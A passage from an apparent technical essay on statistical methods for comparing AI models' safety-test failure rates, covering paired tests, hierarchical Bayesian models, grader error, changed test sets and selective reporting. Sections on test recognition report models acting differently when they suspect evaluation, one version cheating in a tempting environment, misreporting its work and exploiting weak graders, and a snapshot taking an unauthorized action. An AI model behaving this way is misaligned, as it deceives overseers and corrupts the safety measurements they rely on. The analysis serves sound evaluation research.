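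Standard error formulas can account for clustering, but they work poorly with few clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When they grouped the questions into clusters, intervals from clustered standard errors also missed the true score too often in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was reliable at every sample size they tried.

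### Comparing versions case by case

When two versions run on the same test cases, a tester can compare them case by case, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose each version attempts the same 1,000 cases once, and the old version fails 50 while the new one fails 30. An analysis of only these totals can't distinguish the following two situations.

- The versions share 28 failures. Only the old version fails in 22 cases, and only the new one in 2.
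- The versions share 2 failures. Only the old version fails in 48 cases, and only the new one in 28.

McNemar's test, the conventional method for such data, ignores the cases where the versions agree. If the versions have the same failure rate, either one is equally likely to be the one that failed in a case where they disagree. The exact test gives the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The p-values are 0.00004 for the 22–2 split and 0.03 for the 48–28 split.

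The Bayesian counterpart tests whether the coin is fair. Let φ be the probability that the old version is the one that failed, given that exactly one did. No change means φ = 1/2. With a uniform prior on φ, a split of b to c gives a Beta(b + 1, c + 1) posterior, and the Savage-Dickey ratio at 1/2 leads to

B₁₀ = 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ × b! × c! / (b + c + 1)!

This needs no correction because φ is the only unknown. The Bayes factor in favor of a difference is about 2,400 for the 22–2 split but only 2.0 for the 48–28 split. The 48–28 split has a p-value of 0.03, which would usually count as significant, but its Bayes factor is "barely worth mentioning" on Jeffreys's scale.

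We can apply this to the Claude models by counting a version as failing a case if any of its 200 attempts failed. Anthropic does not report which cases each model failed, so the table shows every possible overlap.

| Older and newer version | Only the older fails | Only the newer fails | McNemar p-value | B₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 5.3 |
| | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.3 |
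| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| | 5 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| | 6 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Opus 5, Fable 5.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.7 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05. With five cases, a p-value that low is impossible, since even a 5–0 split gives 0.06. The Bayes factors are at most modest, including those for Fable 5 against its successor, a comparison that looked conclusive when we counted attempts. This analysis is conservative because it ignores how often a version failed in a case, so Opus 5's five failures in one case count the same as a single failure. A better analysis would use the number of failures in each case, and Anthropic would need to publish only 14 numbers per model to make that possible.

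A test that uses only disagreements is also weak when the versions nearly always agree. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft text for it to check, affects the model's safety. Three pairs of models each answered 953 prompts with and without a relaxed form of the method, and the safety or accuracy scores differed on only two to four prompts per pair. McNemar's test gave p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625.

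With so few disagreements, a p-value of 0.5 implies a 2–0 split and 0.625 a 3–1 split. The Bayes factors for a difference are then 1.3 and 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way. But agreement on at least 949 of 953 prompts shows that the two failure rates on that set differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Kadadekar uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference of more than three points. In the main experiment, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, the observed difference was zero, but both scores were at the ceiling, where the interval formula failed.

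Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, also use the prompts on which the two versions agree. They score a prompt 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does and 0 if they do equally well. The average score is the change in accuracy. The developer sets a tolerance in advance, which the method uses to classify the update as an improvement, a worsening or a negligible change. People label one prompt at a time, helped by an automated judge's predictions, and can stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive.

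The method runs four tests, each of which works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, such as "the gain is no larger than the tolerance", starting with a stake of one. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favorable on average, so the stake is unlikely ever to grow large. A test rejects its hypothesis when the stake reaches 2/α, where α is the largest acceptable probability of a wrong decision. The probability of a wrong decision stays within this limit no matter when labelling stops.

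In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a common way of choosing prompts needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. This approach rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, and because an unexpected label on one of those prompts would cause a very large loss, every bet must stay small. Their own method needed fewer labels in total than every alternative they tried. A developer who wants to say that an update changed nothing important could use their method directly, whereas a Savage-Dickey test of exact equality tests a different claim.

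Most comparisons of AI models could pair the models' results on each question. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes unpaired data as uncommon in AI evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian analysis, with a prior that expects two models' results on the same question to be positively correlated. But anyone outside the company who has only the totals from a system card can only run an unpaired analysis.

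### A hierarchical version of the test

A hierarchical model can handle repeated attempts and shared test cases together. Let y be the number of failures by version v in its 200 attempts at test case t, and let p be the probability of failure on each attempt:

yᵥₜ ~ Binomial(200, pᵥₜ)

log-odds of pᵥₜ = μ + αᵥ + bₜ + cᵥₜ

bₜ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

cᵥₜ ~ Normal(0, ω²)

Here μ is the overall level and αᵥ is the version effect, which is higher for a less safe version. The case effect bₜ is high for a test case that is hard for every version. The interaction cᵥₜ allows a case to be unusually hard for one version. The standard deviations of these two effects, τ and ω, are estimated from the data.

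For two versions, the tester sets the version effects to λ/2 and −λ/2, as in the earlier log-odds test, and gives λ a prior that is independent of everything else in the model. B₀₁ is then the Savage-Dickey ratio at λ = 0, which the tester computes from the sampled values of λ alone, again without a correction. To test whether the version effects fall at every step over three versions, the tester gives them independent, identical priors and divides the share of posterior samples with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ by 1/6, as before. The posterior now allows for the chance that another set of test cases would have produced a different order.

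With only 14 cases, the prior on ω matters most. The case effects shift both versions equally, so they largely cancel out of λ, whatever the value of τ. The interactions don't cancel, and averaged over 14 cases they add a variance of 2ω²/14 to the difference between two versions. If ω is 0.5, that variance alone can change the odds of failure by a factor of up to 1.4 either way, as a 95% range. If ω is 2, the factor is 4.4.

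The Claude data provide little evidence for choosing between these values, because Opus 5 failed in only one case and Fable 5.1 in two. A prior that keeps ω close to zero assumes that the interactions are small, while a very wide one allows them to be large enough to hide any difference between the versions. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which puts 95% of its probability below 2, is a reasonable compromise, but the tester should also report results for a narrower and a wider prior.

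Using a prior from another kind of test is risky. In the clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues, ρ equals 1/(1 + d), where d has an exponential prior with mean 1, so the median ρ is 0.59 and the probability that ρ is below 0.1 is about 1 in 8,000. This prior may suit reading tests with several questions on each passage, but the estimates of ρ for Opus 5, and some of those for Fable 5, are well below 0.1.

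Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, used a hierarchical model to analyse two classifiers on many datasets jointly and calculate the probability that their accuracies were practically equivalent. For language models, the best-developed version is the UK AI Security Institute's software, presented in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It handles models with several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within subjects. These models use partial pooling, which draws each group's estimate towards the others, more strongly when the group has little data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

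*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also used *HiBayES*, among other tools, to compare four ways of measuring uncertainty. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates, which can make two models appear to differ when they do not. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results, accounted for the structure, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

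These papers support the hierarchical model but do not provide the Savage-Dickey test. Luettgau and colleagues compare statistical models by how well each should predict new data. They compare AI models by their intervals, inferring a difference if two intervals do not overlap and equivalence if one lies fully within the other. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) likewise advises testers to declare a difference only when the intervals do not overlap.

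This rule is stricter than a test at the 0.05 level. If the results are independent and the 95% intervals are equally wide, the gap must reach about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.006. Comparing separate intervals also loses the benefit of pairing. Inferring equivalence from overlap is worse, because intervals from a very small test are so wide that they nearly always overlap. The posterior for λ, which a hierarchical model already provides, avoids both problems.

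### Versions that share training data or weights

Successive versions often resemble each other, so a tester who learns that one has a low failure rate should expect the next to have a low one too. This resemblance belongs in the prior and does not reduce the effective sample size. Once the two failure rates are fixed, chance failures in one version's test are independent of those in the other's, unless something in the test links them, such as errors by a shared automated grader.

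The Claude tests contain an exception, because the versions sometimes used the same model to answer. When a safety filter detects a risky request about cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened with 10% of requests in the computer-use test, and one of Fable 5.1's two failures came from the older model. In one of the coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The two versions' failure rates, 9.26% and 9.70%, are so close largely because the test was comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. When Fable 5.1 answered directly, which it did 369 times, no attack succeeded. If an older model answers a share f of the requests, the version's failure rate is roughly

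θ = f × θ_old + (1 − f) × θ_new.

A tester who wants to compare the new models should estimate θ_new separately, with one θ_old that both versions share.

To account for ordinary resemblance between versions, the tester can give their log-odds of failure normal priors with standard deviation σ and correlation r. The difference between two versions then has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)), so a higher correlation means the tester expects a smaller change. The prior density at zero is proportional to 1/√(1 − r). Raising r from 0 to 0.9 multiplies that density by 3.2 and, when data are plentiful, lowers B₀₁ by about the same factor.

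The choice of correlation has a smaller effect on B₀₁ when there are only seven failures. If σ is 1.4, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2, 1 or 0.5 for correlations of 0, 0.75 or 0.94. The earlier log-odds analysis of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 used these three standard deviations and gave B₀₁ values of 1.45, 1.06 and 0.98, so the counts are weak evidence whichever correlation the tester chooses.

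The correlation between versions can also change the prior probability of each order. If every pair of versions is equally correlated, the six orders of three versions remain equally likely. But if each version mainly resembles the one just before it, steady trends become more likely. In the table, the chain priors have a correlation of r between neighbors and r² between the first and third versions. In the last row, the two Fable models are instead correlated with each other, and Opus 5 is uncorrelated with both.

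| Prior on the three versions | Density at no difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, relative to independence | Prior probability of a fall at every step | Largest possible Bayes factor against the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| Chain, r = 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Chain, r = 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Fable models correlated at 0.8, Opus 5 separate | 1.0 | 0.07 | 13.9 |

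As r approaches 1, the chain behaves like a series of independent steps, each equally likely to go up or down. The probability of a fall at every step is then 1/4 for three versions and 1/16 for five. The ceiling on the Bayes factor for five versions drops from 120 to 16, so a long run of improvements is much weaker evidence than it appears.

The last row has the opposite effect, because Opus 5's failure rate is unlikely to fall between those of two similar Fable models. The order Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 becomes less probable in advance, so confirming it would be stronger evidence in its favour. But the same prior would pull Fable 5.1's estimated failure rate up towards Fable 5's, making it less certain that Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5. The posterior probability of the order would then be below the earlier 0.86, so a tester can't divide 0.86 by 0.07 and report a Bayes factor of 12.

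## Score changes caused by the test rather than the model

A Bayes factor can show that two observed failure rates differ by more than sampling noise, but it can't show that the models caused the difference, because a failure rate depends on both the model and the test. The developer may have changed the prompts or the grader between versions, or the newer model may be better at recognizing that it is being tested. Running more attempts doesn't fix these problems, because it reduces sampling noise and so makes the Bayes factor for a spurious difference larger.

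### Changed test sets

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% (±0.30) of clearly harmful requests. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reported 97.27% (±0.43) for the same model. Between the two reports, Anthropic had added policy areas to the test and refreshed a small subset of the prompts. It also ran the August test in English only, whereas the May test covered several languages. Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% (±0.29) on the August test.

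The apparent gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is therefore 0.33 percentage points on the May baseline and 1.49 on the August one. The table gives a Bayes factor for each comparison, calculated with the bell-curve formula from Schultzberg and Frånberg. These calculations use the published margins as 95% ranges and a prior standard deviation of one percentage point for the true difference.

| Comparison | Change in failure rate | Bayes factor |
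|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August | −0.33 points | 1.5 for no change |
| Opus 4 in August, Opus 4.1 in August | −1.49 points | about 700,000 for a change |
| Opus 4 in May, Opus 4 in August | +1.16 points | about 1,700 for a change |

The last row compares Opus 4 with itself on two different tests. The evidence for a difference is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale, and in a sense the calculation is right, because the model's failure rates on the two tests are different.

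Anthropic correctly compared Opus 4.1 with the August rerun. Using the older score from the May system card instead would have given almost no evidence of a gain. The May card also reports 98.76% for Opus 4 with additional safeguards, the same as Opus 4.1's score, so a reader who used that figure by mistake could have concluded that nothing had improved.

A moderate change to the test can produce a shift of this size. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 7% of difficult ones. If a tenth of the prompts are difficult, its overall failure rate is 1.6%. If three tenths are difficult, the rate is 2.8%, even though the model responds to each prompt as it did before. These invented overall rates are close to Opus 4's two failure rates, 1.57% and 2.73%, but Anthropic changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the published scores which of them mattered.

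Let d be the difficulty of a test set, on the same log-odds scale as the version effects αᵥ in the hierarchical model. If the developer tests version 1 on set A and version 2 on set B, the difference in log-odds is

(α₂ − α₁) + (d_B − d_A).

The data determine only the sum of the two bracketed terms, the change in safety and the change in test difficulty. More attempts cannot separate them, so any split would come entirely from the prior. Running version 1 on set B as well makes the difficulty term zero, so a developer should test all the versions it compares on the same set. It should also test them at the same time, because graders, software and time limits change over time, and each change adds another term.

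Anthropic now follows this rule for at least some tests. In September 2026 it changed a test in which an automated attacker tries to get a safeguarded model to help with cyberattacks. It removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded one of the graders and set the number of runs at eight per model, then reran the test on four models. In its tables of harmful requests, Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier system cards "due to routine evaluation updates". It is therefore better for outsiders to take every score in a comparison from one table in the newest card.

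But rerunning the old version doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If testers refresh a set by adding prompts on which the current model failed, they select for that model's weaknesses. The next version will have different weaknesses, so it will tend to look safer on those prompts even if the two versions would do equally well on a fresh sample. An attacker trained against older models can make a new one look safer in the same way. Anthropic said it made the 2025 update to keep up with its changing policies, and an update made for that reason would not cause this problem.

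### Grader error

Most large safety tests rely on an automated grader, usually another language model, to decide whether each response was unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe such a grader by two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an unsafe response, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a safe one. A flag can arise in either way, so for a model with true failure rate θ,

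observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

Suppose a new version halves the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the grader has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The observed rate falls only from 1.18% to 1.09%. In 2,800 attempts per version, that is about 33 flags for the old version and 30 for the new one. With the Beta(1, 99) priors used earlier, the Bayes factor favors no change by a factor of about 4, which is mild evidence against a real improvement. It would take about 113,000 attempts per version for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 12,000 with a perfect grader.

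Grader error doesn't bias the test towards either version if the grader's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate and both stay the same across versions. The observed rates are then equal exactly when the true rates are, and otherwise differ in the same direction. The error still makes real differences harder to detect.

The grader recorded five failures for Opus 5 and two for Fable 5.1 in the attack test. A false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 28 false alarms for each model, so the true rate must be well below that. But a rate of only 0.07% could account for both of Fable 5.1's failures. The low counts don't show how many successful attacks the grader missed.

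If testers know the TPR and FPR, they can solve the formula for θ. In practice they have to estimate both rates, which Feng and colleagues do with a small set of human-labelled responses. The estimated TPR is the share of responses labelled unsafe that the grader flags, and the estimated FPR is the share of responses labelled safe that it flags. To certify that a failure rate is below some limit, Feng and colleagues use the same formula to convert the limit into an observed rate, then require an extra margin to allow for sampling error in the graded responses and uncertainty in the TPR and FPR estimates.

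For rare failures, uncertainty in the FPR matters much more than uncertainty in the TPR. In the squared margin, Feng and colleagues multiply the variance of the TPR estimate by the square of the limit, and the variance of the FPR estimate by the square of one minus the limit. With a limit of 0.2%, the first multiplier is four millionths and the second is almost one. If the grader flags ten of 1,000 responses that people labelled safe, the estimated FPR is 1%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate the tester is trying to measure. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 40,000 responses labelled safe.

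A Bayesian test can include the same uncertainty by treating the two rates as nuisance parameters. Write t for the TPR and f for the FPR. Suppose the grader flagged 45 of 50 responses labelled unsafe and ten of 1,000 labelled safe. With uniform priors, the labels and the number of flags yᵥ for version v in n attempts give the model

t ~ Beta(46, 6)

f ~ Beta(11, 991)

yᵥ ~ Binomial(n, f + (t − f)θᵥ).

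The tester puts the usual priors on the average log-odds and on the difference λ, samples all the unknowns together, and computes the Savage-Dickey ratio at λ = 0, as in the hierarchical model.

Both versions share f, so it cancels when we subtract one observed rate from the other, and uncertainty about it has little effect on the estimated change in percentage points. It has a much larger effect on the estimated proportional change. A fall in the observed rate from 1.18% to 1.09% means that the true rate halved if f is 1% and t is 90%, but that it fell by less than a tenth if the grader never makes a mistake.

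A remedy that takes less work is to have people check every flagged response, which in the example is about 33 per version. This removes most of the false positives but doesn't catch failures that the grader missed. Readers need to be careful, because a correct flag can look like a mistake. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming transcripts that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 and suspecting bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the grader was right. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

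#### Graders that change, or treat versions differently

Changing the grader between versions is more dangerous than using a poor grader for both. If the true failure rate stays at 0.2% but the developer upgrades the grader between versions, cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed failure rate drops from 1.18% to 0.68%. With 10,000 attempts per version, the expected number of flags falls from 118 to 68, and the Bayes factor for a change is above 100, which is again "decisive" evidence, but for an improvement that didn't happen. Grading rules can also become stricter. When Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations in 2026, the updated criteria counted partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model did not complete the request.

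Even an unchanged grader can have different error rates for different versions, because the versions write differently. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details to reduce harm. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. Whether these responses are real failures depends on the definition of unsafe behavior. If they aren't, Fable 5.1 has a higher FPR than Opus 5 under the same grader, f no longer cancels, and the tester needs separate human labels for each version.

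Anthropic has also tested whether Claude models grade Claude transcripts leniently. It asks a model to grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior and tells it that either Claude or another developer's model wrote them. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored transcripts labelled as Claude's about 0.1 points higher out of ten. A bias of this kind should mostly cancel when one grader scores two Claude versions, but it would not cancel in a comparison with another developer's model.

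### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this in transcripts from its automated behavioral audit, in which one model probes another with simulated scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

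These figures show how often awareness shaped a choice, but not whether it made the choice safer. cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers can't adjust the safety scores for it.

To see what rising awareness could do, let a be the share of attempts in which it affects behavior:

observed rate = a × θ_aware + (1 − a) × θ_unaware.

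Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time when aware and 2% when unaware. Raising a from 32% to 43% lowers the observed rate from 1.52% to 1.36%, even though the model behaves the same in each state. If the model never failed when aware, the relative fall would be 16%. Greater awareness could also hide a decline in safety. If the observed rate stayed at 1.52% while a rose to 43%, the failure rate when unaware would have risen from 2% to about 2.3%. This could apply to OpenAI's latest models. Mowshowitz notes from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra had similar alignment scores to GPT-6 Astra but showed more signs of awareness.

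If a model recognized a random 32% of attempts as tests and avoided failure in all of them, about 48 of the 70 failures in the attack test would remain, so awareness would poorly explain the fall to five. But the attempts it recognizes are probably not random. Contrived scenarios are easier to recognize and may also provoke the most failures. The 32% also comes from the audit, and the share in the attack test could be quite different.

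The effect of awareness can also change from one version to the next. peralice placed Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

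| Version | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version cheats about 40% less often than the older one without the line and 87% less often with it. A tester who ran only the second condition would report more than twice the improvement, and a Bayes factor would confirm that the improvement was not noise. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the figures come from one environment. Even the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, because it could have recognized the environment without being told. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it misreports its work and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

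Models that recognize a test don't always behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful prompt if complying seems to have no real-world consequences. The researchers located internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models, then increased or decreased it and measured the effect. Another version of the paper, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports a significant effect on safety that differs between models. In some transcripts from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model internally treated the situation as a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and still took an unauthorized action.

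A steady rise in awareness would be a particular problem for tests of the order-constrained hypothesis, because any steady drift across releases that lowers the observed rate will produce a fall at every step. There is some reason to expect such a rise. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes filtering out examples that showed awareness early in training, only for awareness to rise again later, and expects the same wherever developers use reinforcement learning (rewarding models for success at tasks). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

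Testers can't fix this by discarding attempts in which the model mentions a test. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analyzed 32,000 attempts by six models and found that prompt framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than awareness of being tested written in the models' reasoning. The results are correlational, but they suggest that models can react to a test without saying so.

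A better design varies the cues deliberately and runs every version under each condition. Let x be 1 when the prompt identifies itself as a test and 0 otherwise:

log-odds of failure = μ + αᵥ + γᵥx.

The term γᵥ is the effect of the cue on version v, and αᵥ is the version's effect when there is no cue. The Savage-Dickey test then applies to the difference in αᵥ between versions. This adjustment can fail because x records only what the prompt reveals, and a capable model may recognize the test even when x is 0. Developers can also suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness, as the researchers did with open-weight models, but outsiders can't do this for Claude or GPT models because they don't have the weights.

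## What happens to the Bayes factor when only some versions are reported

Even with a fixed test and a reliable grader, a developer can mislead readers by publishing only some of its scores. Selective reporting means publishing results for only some versions, candidates or tests, chosen in a way that depends on their scores. A candidate is any model or checkpoint that the developer tested and could have released or reported.

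### Results that stay unpublished

The best-documented case involves a popularity ranking, not a safety test. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many unreleased variants there and publish only the score of their chosen one. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including a separate vision leaderboard. They never saw those variants' final scores, so they could show that Meta was able to pick its highest scorer, but not that it did. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking.

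Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model twice under different names to find out what such a choice could gain. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so noise easily explains the gap, but a company that published only the higher score would still have moved up the table. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so only the direction is reliable.

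Safety testing also produces scores that outsiders don't see. While training Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots of each (copies saved at different points in training) for dangerous capabilities, and generally ran every test on every snapshot. The public system card gives results for the final models unless otherwise noted. All the snapshots' scores went into an internal report for the chief executive, the board and others who oversee releases. Including every snapshot was cautious, because a dangerous capability in any of them would then count in the decision about safeguards.

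Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

The choice of tests varies too. Anthropic's Transparency Hub summaries feature political even-handedness and honesty for Claude Sonnet 5.5, elections and agent safety for Haiku 5.5, and disordered eating and attempts to escape a sandbox for Opus 5.5. A reader of the summaries alone can't follow one test through the series, although each summary links to a system card that reports more. The summaries also include unwelcome results. For example, under pressure, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed less often than Sonnet 5 did.

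None of this shows that Anthropic chose a model or a test for its score. But outsiders don't know how many candidates went through the computer-use attack test, or whether the results affected which one became Fable 5.1. For example, if Anthropic chose by coding ability alone, and coding ability is unrelated to resistance to attacks, the choice would not have biased the attack score.

### The lowest score among many candidates

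Suppose a developer trains several possible successors to Opus 5 and none of them is any safer. Each has a true failure rate of five in 2,800, the rate observed for Opus 5. The developer makes 2,800 independent attempts on each candidate and publishes only the lowest count. One candidate has a 12% chance of showing two failures or fewer, as Fable 5.1 did. With k candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so is

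1 − 0.876ᵏ,

which is 49% for five candidates and 97% for 27.

| Candidates tested | Average of the published count | Two failures or fewer | One or none | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 12% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 49% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 74% | 34% | 7% |
| 27 | 1.2 | 97% | 67% | 17% |

A naive Bayes factor treats the published count as if the developer had tested only one candidate. With Opus 5's five observed failures and a Beta(1, 99) prior on each failure rate, two failures for the new version favor no change over an improvement by 1.6 to 1. One failure favors an improvement by 1.2 to 1, and no failures favors it by 3.9 to 1. So when the failure rate hasn't changed, the naive Bayes factor favors an improvement 4% of the time with one candidate, 19% with five and 67% with 27.

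The log-odds prior with a standard deviation of 1 puts more weight on small changes, so two failures already favor an improvement by about 1.5 to 1. The Bayes factor then favors a false improvement at least 12%, 49% and 97% of the time. The evidence is still weak in each case, but a developer could truthfully say that it favors an improvement.

### The argument that selection makes no difference

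Many Bayesians would say that the analysis needs no correction, because once the scores are in the calculation, the reason for looking at them adds nothing. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, quotes a 1994 paper in which the statistician Philip Dawid described a posterior distribution as "already fully conditioned on the data".

The proof is short. Write θ for all the unknown failure rates, y for the published scores, and S for the event that the developer chose to publish these scores. Bayes' theorem gives

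p(θ | y, S) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ) × P(S | y, θ).

If the choice depended only on the published scores, the last factor is P(S | y). It is the same for every value of θ, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled to total one, leaving p(θ | y). It also multiplies the probability of the data under both hypotheses, so it cancels in the Bayes factor. If a developer tests 27 candidates, publishes all 27 scores and then draws attention to the best one, a reader who analyzes all 27 therefore gets the same posterior and Bayes factor as if the developer had highlighted none.

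A version of the argument also covers unpublished scores. Suppose each candidate's failure rate is drawn independently from a known prior, and the developer publishes only the lowest failure count. The last factor is then the probability that every other candidate had a higher count. Because the other candidates' failure rates are independent of the winner's, this probability depends on the winner's count but not on its true failure rate, so it cancels as before.

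Senn demonstrates this with simulated drugs. Each drug's true effect comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the measurement adds noise with a variance of 4, so the best estimate of the true effect is a fifth of the measured one. Senn looked at a randomly chosen drug out of ten in 500 simulated trials, and at the drug with the highest measurement out of ten in another 500. The fitted ratio of true to measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the top drugs. The top drugs had higher measurements, but a top drug and a random drug with the same measurement had the same expected true effect.

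The prior replaces the correction for multiple comparisons that a conventional statistician would use. It pulls every estimate towards the average and moves extreme measurements furthest. Senn points out that this assumes a lot, because anyone who knows the prior exactly already knows how effects are distributed across the whole population of drugs. The results for the nine other drugs in the trial then add no information.

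### Candidates that share a failure rate

Model candidates are rarely independent in this sense. Snapshots from one training run share most of their training, so if one resists an attack, the others probably do too. In the extreme case, they all have the same unknown failure rate. The chance that the other candidates did worse than the published count then depends on that rate, so this chance no longer cancels out of the Bayes factor.

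The table shows a hypothetical case in which Fable 5.1's two failures were the lowest count among several candidates. It compares drawing each candidate's failure rate separately from Beta(1, 99) with drawing a single rate that all candidates share. Under the no-change hypothesis, every candidate has the same failure rate as Opus 5.

| Candidates tested | Own rates: probability that Fable 5.1 is safer, if the rates differ | Own rates: B₀₁ | Shared rate: probability that Fable 5.1 is safer, if the rates differ | Shared rate: B₀₁ |
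|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2.8 | 86% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 86% | 1.7 | 65% | 4.7 |
| 27 | 86% | 2.3 | 36% | 4.6 |

If 27 candidates share the same failure rate and Fable 5.1's score is the best of them, the probability that Fable 5.1 is safer than Opus 5 drops from 86% to 36%. When the best of 27 such candidates fails twice, a typical one probably fails about six times, which is slightly worse than Opus 5. The Bayes factor for a failure rate that falls at every step of the Claude series, compared with the unconstrained model, would drop from 5.1 to 2.1.

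The columns for candidates with their own rates show a limit of Dawid's argument that matters for the Savage-Dickey test. The 86% doesn't change, as the argument predicts, but B₀₁ does, because the no-change hypothesis makes the candidates share a rate. Given Opus 5's five failures, the probability that the best of five candidates fails twice is about 20% under no change and 11% in the unconstrained model, so B₀₁ is 1.7. For a single candidate, the probabilities were 8.8% and 3.2%. With independent priors, hiding the other candidates' scores doesn't change the posterior within the unconstrained model, but it can still change the result of a test of equality.

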